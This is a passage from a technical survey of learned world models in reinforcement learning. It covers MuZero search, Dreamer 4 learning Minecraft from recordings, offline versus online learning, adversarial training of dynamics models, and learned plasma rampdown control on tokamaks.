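He et al. next tested the search with and without the policy prior. To isolate the dynamics model, they replaced the learned value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. They compared the results with those of the same search using the true dynamics.

Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance less when the search used the true dynamics, which suggests that the learned model contributed to the failure. This was not the case in Breakout, so the search itself may have contributed to the failure there, since it relied on random play and looked only 32 steps ahead.

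When guided by the prior and given enough simulations, search in the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true dynamics. In Breakout, search in the learned model never did better than the prior alone.

The prior helps because MuZero trains it to match the visit counts of past searches, and those searches also chose the moves in the recorded games. An action with a high prior therefore usually appears many times in the data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that simulations guided by the prior had smaller prediction errors than those that started from equal probabilities. The effect resembles pessimism because unfamiliar actions get few visits, although MuZero never estimates its uncertainty.

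However, the prior also steers the search away from good actions that are unfamiliar. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree it can rely on the prior because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues observe, the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. Illegal moves and legal moves that neither side has ever chosen are equally absent from those games, so both end up with a prior near zero.

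When there is an opponent, the prior also guides which of the opponent's replies the search considers, so a plan can look safe only because its refutation has a low prior. Attacks on the Go program KataGo have found winning play of a kind that self-play had missed. The experiments by He and colleagues can't measure this problem, because all three tasks have a single player and so lack an opponent who might seek out states where the model is wrong.

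### The model in board games

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero models for Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They trained a decoder network to turn each hidden state back into a board or screen. In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for a few steps ahead but blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, the decoded screens degraded sooner, and the decoder couldn't recover the ball in Breakout even without lookahead.

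Errors were generally larger on positions from the first games of training than on those from recent games. The program had played those early games itself, but its later play did not resemble them. Coverage can therefore shrink, so a strategy that was once familiar can become unfamiliar.

Guei and colleagues also explain how a search can work with inaccurate predictions. Q averages the predicted values from many simulations. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so Q was much more accurate than a single prediction. They argue that if the average error tends to zero, the usual proof that such a search finds the best action still applies. This argument is convincing for random errors, but it doesn't cover a mistake that consistently favours the same bad plan, as in the model of Doom whose monsters stopped firing.

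Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between Atari and Go. In Atari, MuZero stopped improving at around 100 simulations. In Go, it matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than MuZero's searches in training. This is good evidence that the Go model is accurate well beyond the five steps ahead it was trained to predict, at least along the lines of play that the prior suggests.

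Some control tasks need little search, and a larger search can change a planner's actions without improving its results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* that one planner for a pushing task succeeded 96% of the time whether it scored 2,400 or 9,000 action sequences, even though its actions differed between the two.

### The same search on fixed data

MuZero can also learn without new games. Its Reanalyse variant searches stored positions again with the latest network, which often gives a better policy to learn from. *MuZero Unplugged* applies Reanalyse to fixed datasets. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that it outperformed earlier offline methods on a benchmark of recorded Atari games and continuous control tasks, with no special treatment for offline data.

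*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examines conditions in which MuZero Unplugged might work poorly, including limited data coverage and environments with chance. It replaces the tree search with a single predicted step. It reports that this one-step method scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged on the Atari benchmark and reached the same score in 1 hour instead of 17.8 hours. If one step works better than a tree search, the offline gains probably depend little on finding long, untried sequences of actions.

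### Learning the model together with a set of strategies

MuZero generates its data by playing itself, so the only opponents in the data are versions of MuZero. Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, collect data from a growing set of strategies. They build on PSRO (policy-space response oracles), a method that repeats three steps.

1. Play the current strategies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table, called an *empirical game*.
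2. Solve the table as if those strategies were the only ones available.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy that does well against that solution, and add it to the set.

The third step produces one-sided deviations from the current solution. Cui and Du's theorem for zero-sum games requires the data to cover such deviations from the equilibrium, but PSRO supplies only those that training happens to find. Smith and Wellman's version, Dyna-PSRO, trains a world model on all the games these steps generate and uses it to speed up the third step.

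Smith and Wellman (2024) tested the effect of variety in the training data using Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples that grow back faster when more are left nearby. They trained seven world models, each on a million transitions generated by a different combination of a random policy and two PSRO policies. They then tested every model on all 16 pairings of those three policies and a fourth that no model had seen. The published version of their paper gives the models' errors in predicting what the players would see next.

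| PSRO policies in the data | Without random play | With random play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.63 |
| First only | 5.33 | 1.99 |
| Second only | 4.25 | 1.83 |
| Both | 3.76 | 1.45 |

Each added policy lowered the error, and random play lowered it most. But adding random play to the two PSRO policies also reduced the share of correct predictions from 0.83 to 0.68, and it made no measurable difference to the error in predicted rewards. The model trained on all three policies recognised only 37% of the rewards, but this was the best result, probably because competitive players strip the orchard and leave few apples to learn from, while a random player leaves plenty for its partner.

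The world model also helped with a new opponent. Smith and Wellman trained a response to the fourth policy and measured its return in the real game. Learning from real play alone gave 23.0. Practising in the model first raised the return to 31.2, and adding a one-step lookahead with the model during play raised it to 44.1. Lookahead without practice gave only 10.0, perhaps because the learner's value estimates were unreliable on states predicted by the model. With a worse world model, practice and lookahead together gave 21.0, no better than real play alone.

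In the full comparison, Smith and Wellman measured *regret*, the total that players could gain by switching strategies. Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret in Harvest after 3.2 million short stretches of real play, while PSRO's lowest regret within 20 million stretches was 5.45. Dyna-PSRO also had lower regret in an image-based version of Harvest and in an extended form of rock-paper-scissors. But these figures count only switches to strategies that one of the two methods had found, so players might still gain more by switching to an unknown strategy.

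Smith and Wellman tried using the learned model instead of real games to fill in the payoff table, but compounding errors made both the payoffs and the resulting solutions quite inaccurate. Their experiments support using a learned model to propose strategies and real games to evaluate them.

### Rules written as code

A model written as explicit rules can generalize further beyond its data. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a large language model the written rules of a game and records of a few randomly played games. The language model writes a Python program that computes the legal moves, the next state and the result. Each recorded transition becomes a test, and the language model revises the program until it passes every test or the allowed attempts run out. A tree search then uses the program to choose moves.

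Random games contain little skilled play, so a good strategy has to come mainly from the search. Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model had never seen them. Their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten. Gemini, a language model from the same year, chose its moves directly. A correct rule holds even in positions that no recorded game reached, so the search can rely on its predictions there. But much of this knowledge comes from the written rules, so the result doesn't show that a program can recover a game's dynamics from records alone.

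A code model can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a rule to a small board game that the player with more material wins if play reaches the move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. A code model without the rule can pass every test drawn from random play, and it agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states its own search visited. Yet in 4,800 games, a player using a hand-built equivalent of the faulty model scored 0.404 against a player using the true rules, where an equal match would give about 0.495.

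Aguilar Martín puts the expected harm from an omitted rule that the tests fail to catch at

(loss in score from the missing rule) × (1 − q)ᴺ,

where q is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of random games in the test. Here the loss is 0.091 and q is 0.025. A test of 20 games would miss the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games about 8%. If random play triggered a rule only once in 10,000 games, even 2,000 test games would miss it 82% of the time. Adding examples of the rule in action didn't help, because the language models encoded rules that they were given but never inferred the missing one. Small games with complete written rules showed no such problem.

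Aguilar Martín found an easy remedy in Beacon, a purpose-built game in which players must infer hidden information. A program with a faulty inference step passed 2,000 random test games without a mismatch, then lost every real game. Replacing a single random game with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. An adversarial search for disagreements between the program and the true game also exposed it after examining only 17 states, but such a search can become impossibly long in larger games. Both checks compare the program with a correct version of the rules, which is unavailable when the system is known only through recordings.

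## Dreamer 4 and Minecraft learned from recordings alone

Dreamer 4, a later version of the Dreamer system, learned to play Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game itself. In Minecraft, a video game, players dig up materials in a randomly generated world and make them into tools. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested whether the program could find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier programs had found diamonds, but only after practising in the game. Hafner and colleagues claimed that Dreamer 4 was the first to do so from recordings alone.

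The recordings came from contractors hired by OpenAI. They consist of 2,541 hours of video at 20 frames per second, every mouse movement and key press, and a log of events such as mining a block or crafting a tool.

### Building the model and training inside it

The world model consists of two networks. A *tokenizer* with 400 million parameters compresses each frame into 8,192 numbers, about one for every 80 raw pixel values. It learns by reconstructing frames with a random share of each image hidden, up to 90%. A dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters then predicts the next compressed frame from the actions and the last 192 frames (9.6 seconds).

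The dynamics model produces a frame by starting from random noise and refining it in four steps. During training it receives recorded frames mixed with varying amounts of noise and learns to recover the clean versions. It also learns to match the result of two small refinements with one large one, so four steps nearly match the quality that usually takes 64. The model generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

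A person tested Dreamer 4's model by attempting 16 ordinary tasks inside it, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model of Minecraft, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still has a short memory, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

The next phase is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues used the event log to label 20 tasks, from mining a log to mining a diamond. For a given task, new outputs of the same network learn to predict the player's next actions and whether the task is complete. Task completion serves as the reward. The cloning uses only stretches of play in which someone completes one of the tasks. The dynamics model trains on ordinary stretches instead, because training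 only on successes would make its predictions too optimistic.

Finally, reinforcement learning improves the cloned policy inside the model. Each imagined run starts from a recorded moment. The policy acts, the dynamics model predicts the frames that follow, and the reward output scores them. An action's *advantage* is the return that followed it minus the return the program expected from that state. Training reduces

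½ × (average of ln π(a|s) where the advantage is negative) − ½ × (average of ln π(a|s) where it is not) + 0.3 × (average of KL(π‖π₀)).

The first two terms make an action less likely if it did worse than expected and more likely otherwise. In the third, π₀ is a frozen copy of the cloned policy, and KL(π‖π₀) is the sum over actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. If the new policy always takes action a in some state, the penalty there is −ln π₀(a), which is 1.2 if the clone took that action 30% of the time, 6.9 if it took it 0.1% of the time, and infinite if it never took it.

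This term keeps the policy near the recordings, much as MuZero's prior keeps its search near familiar moves. But because it applies to each step separately, it still allows new sequences. Suppose the clone gives a 30% probability to each of 20 successive actions, which together last one second. The clone would produce the whole sequence about once in 29 billion attempts, but a policy that always produced it would incur a penalty of only 1.2 per step.

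### Results up to the diamond

Hafner and colleagues tested each program in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which a program obtained each item. The three cloning columns show programs that only copy the contractors. One started from Dreamer 4's world model, so it is Dreamer 4 before reinforcement learning. Another started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on images and text, and the third was trained from scratch. VPT is an earlier OpenAI program.

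| Item | Dreamer 4 | Cloning from the world model | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
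| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved success on the hard items but made no difference on the easy ones. It also cut the average time to get an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. But most of the improvement in the iron pickaxe success rate came before reinforcement learning began to search for better play. Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the rate from 0.6% to 16.9%.

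Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven games, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which Dreamer 4 made in 290 games. If the cloned policy had found diamonds as often in the 169 games where it made a pickaxe, it would have found about four instead of none. Making more pickaxes therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest may come from having more time left or from luck.

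Practice in the real game works far better. After reinforcement learning in Minecraft itself, VPT gets diamonds in about 20% of games, according to *Interpretability in Action* (2024). Hafner and colleagues put that practice at 194,000 hours of play.

The version of VPT in the table had no such practice. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first trained a network on contractor recordings to infer which keys a player pressed from the frames before and after. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, trained a policy to imitate the players, and then trained that policy further on videos of the early game. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data, but that figure includes all 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues collected before filtering. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT learned from.

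VPT was also at a disadvantage because it received no instructions about what to do next. Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list of 25 instructions, which starts with mining ten logs and crafting twenty planks and ends with mining diamonds. Without these instructions, the policy cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games instead of 16.9%.

The long-range plan also comes from the list. Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997 per frame, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. Reinforcement learning in the model makes the program better at each task on the list, but people chose the tasks and their order.

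### Diamonds in the recordings

Diamond mining was almost certainly in the training data. *STEVE-1* (2023), which trained another Minecraft program on some of the same recordings, describes one of the five released subsets as "obtain diamond pickaxe". Dreamer 4 trained on all five, and its researchers used recorded events to label 20 tasks, including mining a diamond. Contractors had 10 to 20 minutes for assignments like the pickaxe one. Baker and colleagues put the median time for a proficient player to craft diamond tools at more than 20 minutes, so many contractors probably ran out of time before finishing the pickaxe, but they may still have found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues don't report how many found one.

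The program could hardly have learned to get diamonds without such examples, because its reward comes from a network that learned from the recordings to recognise when each task is complete. If the recordings had contained no diamonds, the network would have had no examples of success at that task to learn from.

Dreamer 4 clearly beat imitation of the recordings, even imitation restricted to successful stretches of play. Comparing it with the average recording is less useful, because many contractors were building houses or playing freely rather than looking for diamonds. Those who were looking probably found them much more often than Dreamer 4, which did so once in 140 games.

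Dreamer 4 offers only limited evidence of new combinations, because some contractors had probably completed the same steps in the same order, and the list of instructions supplied that order anyway. It does have to assemble a 20-minute run from short pieces, since every test game takes place in a new world and the longest training clip lasts 12.8 seconds. A proper test of stitching would remove every complete diamond run from the data and keep the parts, like the simulated kitchen recordings that contain no complete solution. The result is best described as faster and more reliable execution of recorded steps, and it gives no evidence of a kind of behaviour that the contractors never showed.

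A separate experiment on the world model comes closer to testing unrecorded actions. Minecraft's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, look very different from its main world. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but supplied the players' actions only for the main world. They then measured how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two, on a scale where 0% matches a model trained without actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. It scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. A model can therefore apply what it learns about actions in one place to others where it has never seen them labelled.

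This goes beyond the recorded combinations, but only slightly. The predictions covered 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and the test actions came from human players. The model also needed training video of the places themselves. In an earlier trial without any Nether video, its predictions there were poor.

### What an agent loses without fresh data

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good enough model makes real practice unnecessary, as Dreamer 4's success might suggest. They used DreamerV3, the previous version, on 31 tasks. Eighteen involve simulated bodies that walk, run or reach, eight involve a robot arm, and five are simplified Atari games. For each task they trained three kinds of agent.

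- The *active* agent learned in the usual way, by acting in the environment and adding the results to its data.
- The *passive* agent learned from the active agent's complete data and collected none of its own.
- The *tandem* agent received exactly the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, but started from different random weights.

The offline agents generally did worse, but how much worse varied widely. In a maze where a ball must roll to a goal, the active agent succeeded and both offline agents failed completely. In Space Invaders, the passive agent did no worse than the active one and learned faster, because it had good games to learn from at the start.

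The tandem agent's failures are the most puzzling, because in ordinary curve-fitting two networks trained on the same data usually end up about equally good. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by *self-correction*. Like MuZero, the active agent tries out whatever its model overrates, and the results correct the model. A tandem agent starts from different weights and so makes different mistakes, but its data contain corrections for the active agent's mistakes, so its policy keeps exploiting errors that the data don't correct.

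The measurements fit this account. In the maze, the cells on the active agent's final route had been visited a median of 650 times in its data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The offline agents kept predicting high returns for runs that earned little. At one point, the passive agent's model produced an image with the ball near the goal while the real ball was far away.

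A better model alone didn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave tandem agents an exact copy of the active agent's model at every step of training. The loss in performance almost disappeared for a hopping robot but remained large for a four-legged robot. A policy can evidently go wrong even when its model keeps receiving corrections, if those corrections address a different policy's mistakes.

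Passive agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's data, when it was already playing well, did worse than those trained on a mixture, because experts rarely visit the states a learner reaches by mistake. Adding an exploration reward during data collection helped, though on hard tasks data from pure exploration contained too little of the task itself.

When passive agents could add data from their own runs at regular intervals, amounting to 10% of the total, they generally matched the active agent's performance. At 1%, training became unstable on some tasks, and a few agents did worse than with no fresh data. An adaptive version collected data only when the model's error on the agent's own runs exceeded 1.35 times its error on recorded runs. It got similar results with an average of 5.67% fresh data, ranging from none on two tasks to 20.31% on one.

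That average understates how much the adaptive agent used the environment. The agent played four real episodes for every 5,000 steps of training to decide whether it needed data. An episode in the maze lasts 500 steps, so each check took 2,000 steps, none of which went into the training data. For a robot that can't safely be tested, these checks would be as much of an obstacle as the training.

Several differences from these agents may have protected Dreamer 4. It had far more data, from many people with different goals, and its penalty for departing from the cloned policy kept it close to states that people had visited. DreamerV3 has no such penalty. Hafner and colleagues report that the balance between the three terms of their objective hardly matters in practice, but they don't report results without the penalty, so how much it helped is unknown.

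### Plans that act as adversarial inputs

A planner that follows the model's gradients can exploit the model's errors even more directly than a policy can, as Agrawal and colleagues found in the maze task where predicted and real distances diverged. It starts with a random sequence of actions. It then computes how a slight change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, changes all the actions in the direction that reduces that distance, and repeats these two steps a hundred times or more. Researchers use the same procedure to make *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. Here the input is the plan, and the wrong answer is a prediction that the plan reaches the goal.

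"Adversarial" in this sense doesn't imply a second player, and none of these cases has an opponent that adapts to the program. Minecraft's monsters and the Atari enemies follow fixed rules, and the robot tasks have no enemies.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to retrain the model on its planner's mistakes. They ran the planned actions in the true simulator, recorded the actual outcomes, and added these corrected rollouts to the training data. This is self-correction in Chen and colleagues' sense, and it requires access to the environment.

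The second remedy needs only the recordings. For each recorded latent state z, action a and next state z′, the training program looks for small changes δ to the state and action that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. It then trains the model to predict z′ anyway. Formally, it minimises over the model f the average of

max over δ_z and δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

with a limit on the size of each change. In practice it approximates the maximum with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which only doubles the computation of ordinary training.

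The table shows the percentage of 50 trials in which each planner reached the goal. The tasks are pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), going through a door between two rooms (Wall), and moving a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Sampling means trying many action sequences and keeping the best.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on corrected rollouts | After adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
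|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training helped everywhere, and with it the gradient planner matched or beat the sampling planner in about a tenth of the computing time. On two further tasks, with a rope and with loose particles, the gradient planner also matched or nearly matched the sampling planner. Corrected rollouts helped only in PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues blame the errors on the shape of the model's predictions and conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause. The original model's predicted distance has many small dips where gradient descent gets stuck, and adversarial training smoothed these out while corrected rollouts did not.

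This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that fresh data repaired most of the loss. The two results may be compatible, because a policy network changes gradually and can be corrected along the way, while a gradient planner optimises each plan from scratch and can find a new flaw each time. Agrawal and colleagues also made only one pass over the corrected rollouts, so more retraining might have worked better.

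Adversarial training adds no information about what happens outside the recordings. It trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions in slightly different states. This assumption is false wherever a small change matters, such as at the edge of a doorway. Very large changes to the latent states did make planning worse. The method therefore removes false shortcuts near recorded behaviour but doesn't make predictions far from it more reliable. The tests didn't require such predictions either. In PushT, for example, each goal was a state that a recorded demonstration had reached 25 steps after the starting point, so a successful plan only had to reach a state the demonstrator had already reached.

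## Plasma control designed in a learned model and run on tokamaks

Operators of fusion machines raise performance in steps, so they often need predictions for plasmas that nobody has run before. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. The plasma carries a large electric current. In a *disruption*, operators suddenly lose control of the plasma, which can damage the machine. To end a run (a *shot*) safely, they carry out a *rampdown*, lowering the current and the heating until the plasma holds little energy. But a rampdown can itself push the plasma towards instability.

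*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes a dynamics model fitted to past rampdowns at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, and used to design new ones. The paper cites JET, a larger tokamak, as a reason for care when raising the current. An increase of about 15% there raised the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%. Because plasmas vary from shot to shot, the TCV team trained for rampdowns that would work under many conditions, chosen at random rather than by an adversary.

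### A model that mixes physics and neural networks

The TCV model tracks two main quantities, the plasma's stored thermal energy W and its density n. The energy changes according to

dW/dt = −W/τ + I²N₁ − nVN₂ + P.

The first term is heat leaking out of the plasma, and τ is the *confinement time*, roughly how long the plasma holds its heat. The second is heating by the current I, and the third is energy lost as radiation from a plasma of volume V. P is the power that operators add with particle beams or microwaves. N₁ and N₂ are outputs of a neural network. A similar equation tracks the number of particles.

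The confinement time is the product of three factors. The first is a power law in the current, density, heating power and shape, with exponents fitted to the data. The second is a neural network's correction, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. The third applies in *H-mode*, a state of better confinement that the plasma leaves when the heating drops below a threshold.

Standard formulas then convert these quantities into warning signs of instability. The *Greenwald fraction*, for example, is the density divided by an approximate limit above which plasmas tend to disrupt. It equals nπa²/I, where a is the *minor radius*, half the width of the plasma's cross-section.

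This structure gives the model some basis for extrapolation. At the same density and size, raising the current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes (kA) lowers the Greenwald fraction by 18%, whether or not the data contain such a shot. The confinement time is less certain because its exponents come from the data, but the network can't move it more than 25% from the value given by the fitted laws. The model has no formula for one important quantity, the *vertical growth rate*, and relies on a network alone to predict it. This rate measures how fast the plasma would run away up or down if control lapsed.

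Wang and colleagues used 442 past shots with at least partly complete rampdowns, 311 for training and 131 for validation. Only five shots were near the high-performance regime of interest, with high pressure and a density near the limit, and all five had incomplete rampdowns. After the main training, they adjusted only the confinement laws, using the 44 shots with currents of 200 kA or less. Because there were so few of these shots, they set none aside to test this second phase.

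On the 131 validation shots, the model predicted most quantities to within tens of percent over a full rampdown, though errors could be large in the worst 5% of cases. Earlier plasma models built from unstructured networks often needed thousands of shots.

### Training a schedule on uncertain plasmas

The policy in this experiment is a schedule for the current, the beam power, the minor radius and the *elongation* (the plasma's height relative to its width). Operators program it before the shot, so it cannot respond to what the plasma does. TCV had already run learned controllers that do respond to measurements. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated them on plasmas of various shapes, but they were trained in a physics-based simulator. Wang and colleagues argue that schedules designed in advance suit safety-critical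 machines better than learned real-time control.

The goal is to bring the plasma down to 40 kA of current and 0.5 kilojoules (kJ) of energy quickly without a disruption. At each time step before that, the schedule receives a constant penalty plus penalties that grow with the remaining current and energy. It also receives a penalty of 1,000 for each "soft" limit the plasma crosses and 50,000 for each "hard" one. Wang and colleagues' preprint lists the limits used for the last four shots.

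| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | At most 0.8 | At most 1.0 |
| Poloidal beta (plasma pressure relative to the magnetic pressure from the current) | At most 1.75 | – |
| Vertical growth rate | At most 750 per second | – |
| Safety factor (how tightly the magnetic field winds near the plasma's edge) | At least 3.2 | At least 2 |

The team based these limits on earlier rampdown studies, a survey of disruptions at TCV and what physicists know about the scenario. Nobody has a complete theory of disruptions, so a schedule can stay within every limit and still fail for a reason the limits don't cover.

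The training program tests each candidate schedule on many simulated plasmas, half of which start in H-mode. Each plasma has its own random errors. For example, its confinement time is multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 7.5%, and its radiated power by one with a standard deviation of 50%. A schedule is penalized for crossing a limit only if the chance of crossing it exceeds 5%, because a schedule that avoided every limit in every simulation would probably be very slow, and a slow rampdown has its own risks. Testing this many plasmas is practical because the model can simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor.

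RAMBO searches for the worst model that is consistent with the data, whereas here people decide what varies and by how much. They based some of the ranges on past measurements and chose others ad hoc, after a problem appeared in the experiment. Any source of error they left out has no effect on the schedule.

### What went wrong on the machine

The experiment began with a high-performance plasma at 140 kA. Two shots with an unoptimised rampdown disrupted while the plasma still had about 80 kA and 4 kJ. The first optimised schedule reached the target current and energy before disrupting, but the plasma did not follow the planned position or shape, because an old term in the control software generated the wrong signal for its radial position. The team spent two more shots on this fault and had fixed it by the fourth.

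The fourth shot still disrupted, this time because the plasma moved vertically out of control. The planned path had a tolerable vertical growth rate as long as the plasma stayed exactly where the schedule put it. In the real shot, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly off, which increased the growth rate about tenfold. The optimiser's simulations included no positioning errors, so it had found a schedule that depended on perfect positioning.

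Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the training, and the new schedules shrank the plasma's minor radius less. This kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which probably helped to stabilise it. With no gap error, the growth rate in one of the later shots would have been slightly higher than in the failed shot. But the later shot had similar gap errors without a large rise in the growth rate, so the new schedule performed much better under real conditions.

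The team retrained the model and the schedule four times as new shots came in, each time in less than ten hours on one graphics processor. The last five shots all ended at low current and energy, except that a software fault made the current spike at the very end of one. For that shot, Wang and colleagues use the lowest current before the spike as the final value, because they expect future machines to have protection against such faults.

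The schedules also got faster. The unoptimised rampdown held the current steady at first, while the beam power and density fell, and the early optimised schedules did much the same. After retraining, one schedule for the 140 kA plasma began to lower the current immediately without reaching the density limit. This was an improvement, but Wang and colleagues call the optimised schedules relatively simple and suggest that a human expert with access to the model might have found similar ones.

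### The test at 170 kA

On the last day, the team also raised the current from 140 to 170 kA, again with high pressure and a density near the limit. The training data contained no rampdowns from this scenario. Before the shots, the team fixed the schedule and recorded the predicted range for each quantity. This *predict-first* procedure prevents anyone from adjusting the model after seeing the results and presenting its output as a forecast.

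Both attempts ended successfully, below the 40 kA target current. One stayed largely within the predicted ranges, and the predictions of stored energy and density were accurate. Most of the error came from poor control of the plasma's shape, which affected the safety factor and made the plasma leave H-mode earlier than expected. This shot started near the density limit, yet the schedule lowered the current immediately while keeping the Greenwald fraction roughly constant.

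The other attempt departed further from the predictions. It lost beam power and began the rampdown with a *tearing mode*, an instability in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects to form islands that leak energy. The plasma survived anyway, which is encouraging for the schedule's robustness but is weak evidence about the model's accuracy, because the model included neither event.

Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a schedule that worked half the time would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. And the team did not try an unoptimised rampdown at 170 kA, so we can't tell from the test whether an ordinary schedule would have failed.

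Wang and colleagues also compared their shots across the whole experiment with earlier high-performance ones. The probability of such a large difference in final energy arising by chance was 0.0025 without the two debugging shots and 0.0020 with them. For final current, the probabilities were 0.024 and 0.12, so that improvement is statistically significant only without the debugging shots. They urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time, for example with the condition of its walls. The paper describes the comparison group inconsistently, as five shots above one pressure threshold in the text and as all shots above a lower one in a caption.

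### A familiar current in an unfamiliar plasma

Whether 170 kA was new to the model depends on what the low-performance shots contained. The second training phase used only the 44 shots at or below 200 kA, and that number suggests most of the dataset ran at higher currents. If so, 170 kA is well inside the recorded range. Rampdowns from above 200 kA would also pass through 170 kA unless they disrupted first. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any low-performance shot started its rampdown at that current.

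The novelty was therefore probably a new combination of familiar values rather than a new range of current. It was still more demanding than the warehouse cart's stitched route, because no recorded rampdown had started from this combination of current, pressure and density. The nearest data were low-performance shots at similar or higher currents and the experiment's own high-performance shots at 140 kA.

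The physics equations are the assumption that links this region to the data, as the additive rule does in the two-by-two game. The two shots at 170 kA test that assumption directly, though only over a small step. Wang and colleagues claim only small extrapolations, and they argue that these are enough for machines that will raise their performance gradually, with the model retrained after each step.

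### A data-driven model at HL-3

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of HL-3, a tokamak in southwestern China, that uses no physics equations. A recurrent network takes the last 30 milliseconds of measurements and coil voltages and predicts the next values of the plasma's current, shape and position, and of the currents in the magnetic coils. The full dataset has 832 shots.

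To test extrapolation, they trained a version of the model on shots with currents from 300 to 600 kA and tested it on shots at 700 kA, outside that range. Its predictions missed the true current by 152.6 kA and never reached 700 kA. Adding two or four shots at 700 kA to the training data cut the error by 90%, and with six the model was almost as accurate as with all 67 available. Even with no 700 kA shots in the training data, predictions of the plasma's shape degraded much less than predictions of its current.

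The step up in current was about 17% at HL-3 and 21% at TCV, but this difference is weak evidence that physics equations helped, because the two models handle the current differently. The HL-3 model had to predict the plasma current from the coil voltages. In the TCV model, the rate of change of the current is one of the actions, so the current follows by simple addition and doesn't have to be predicted. The TCV study itself provides better evidence for physics structure, since adding an explicit term for H-mode improved predictions, even though a neural network could in principle have learned the same effect from enough data.

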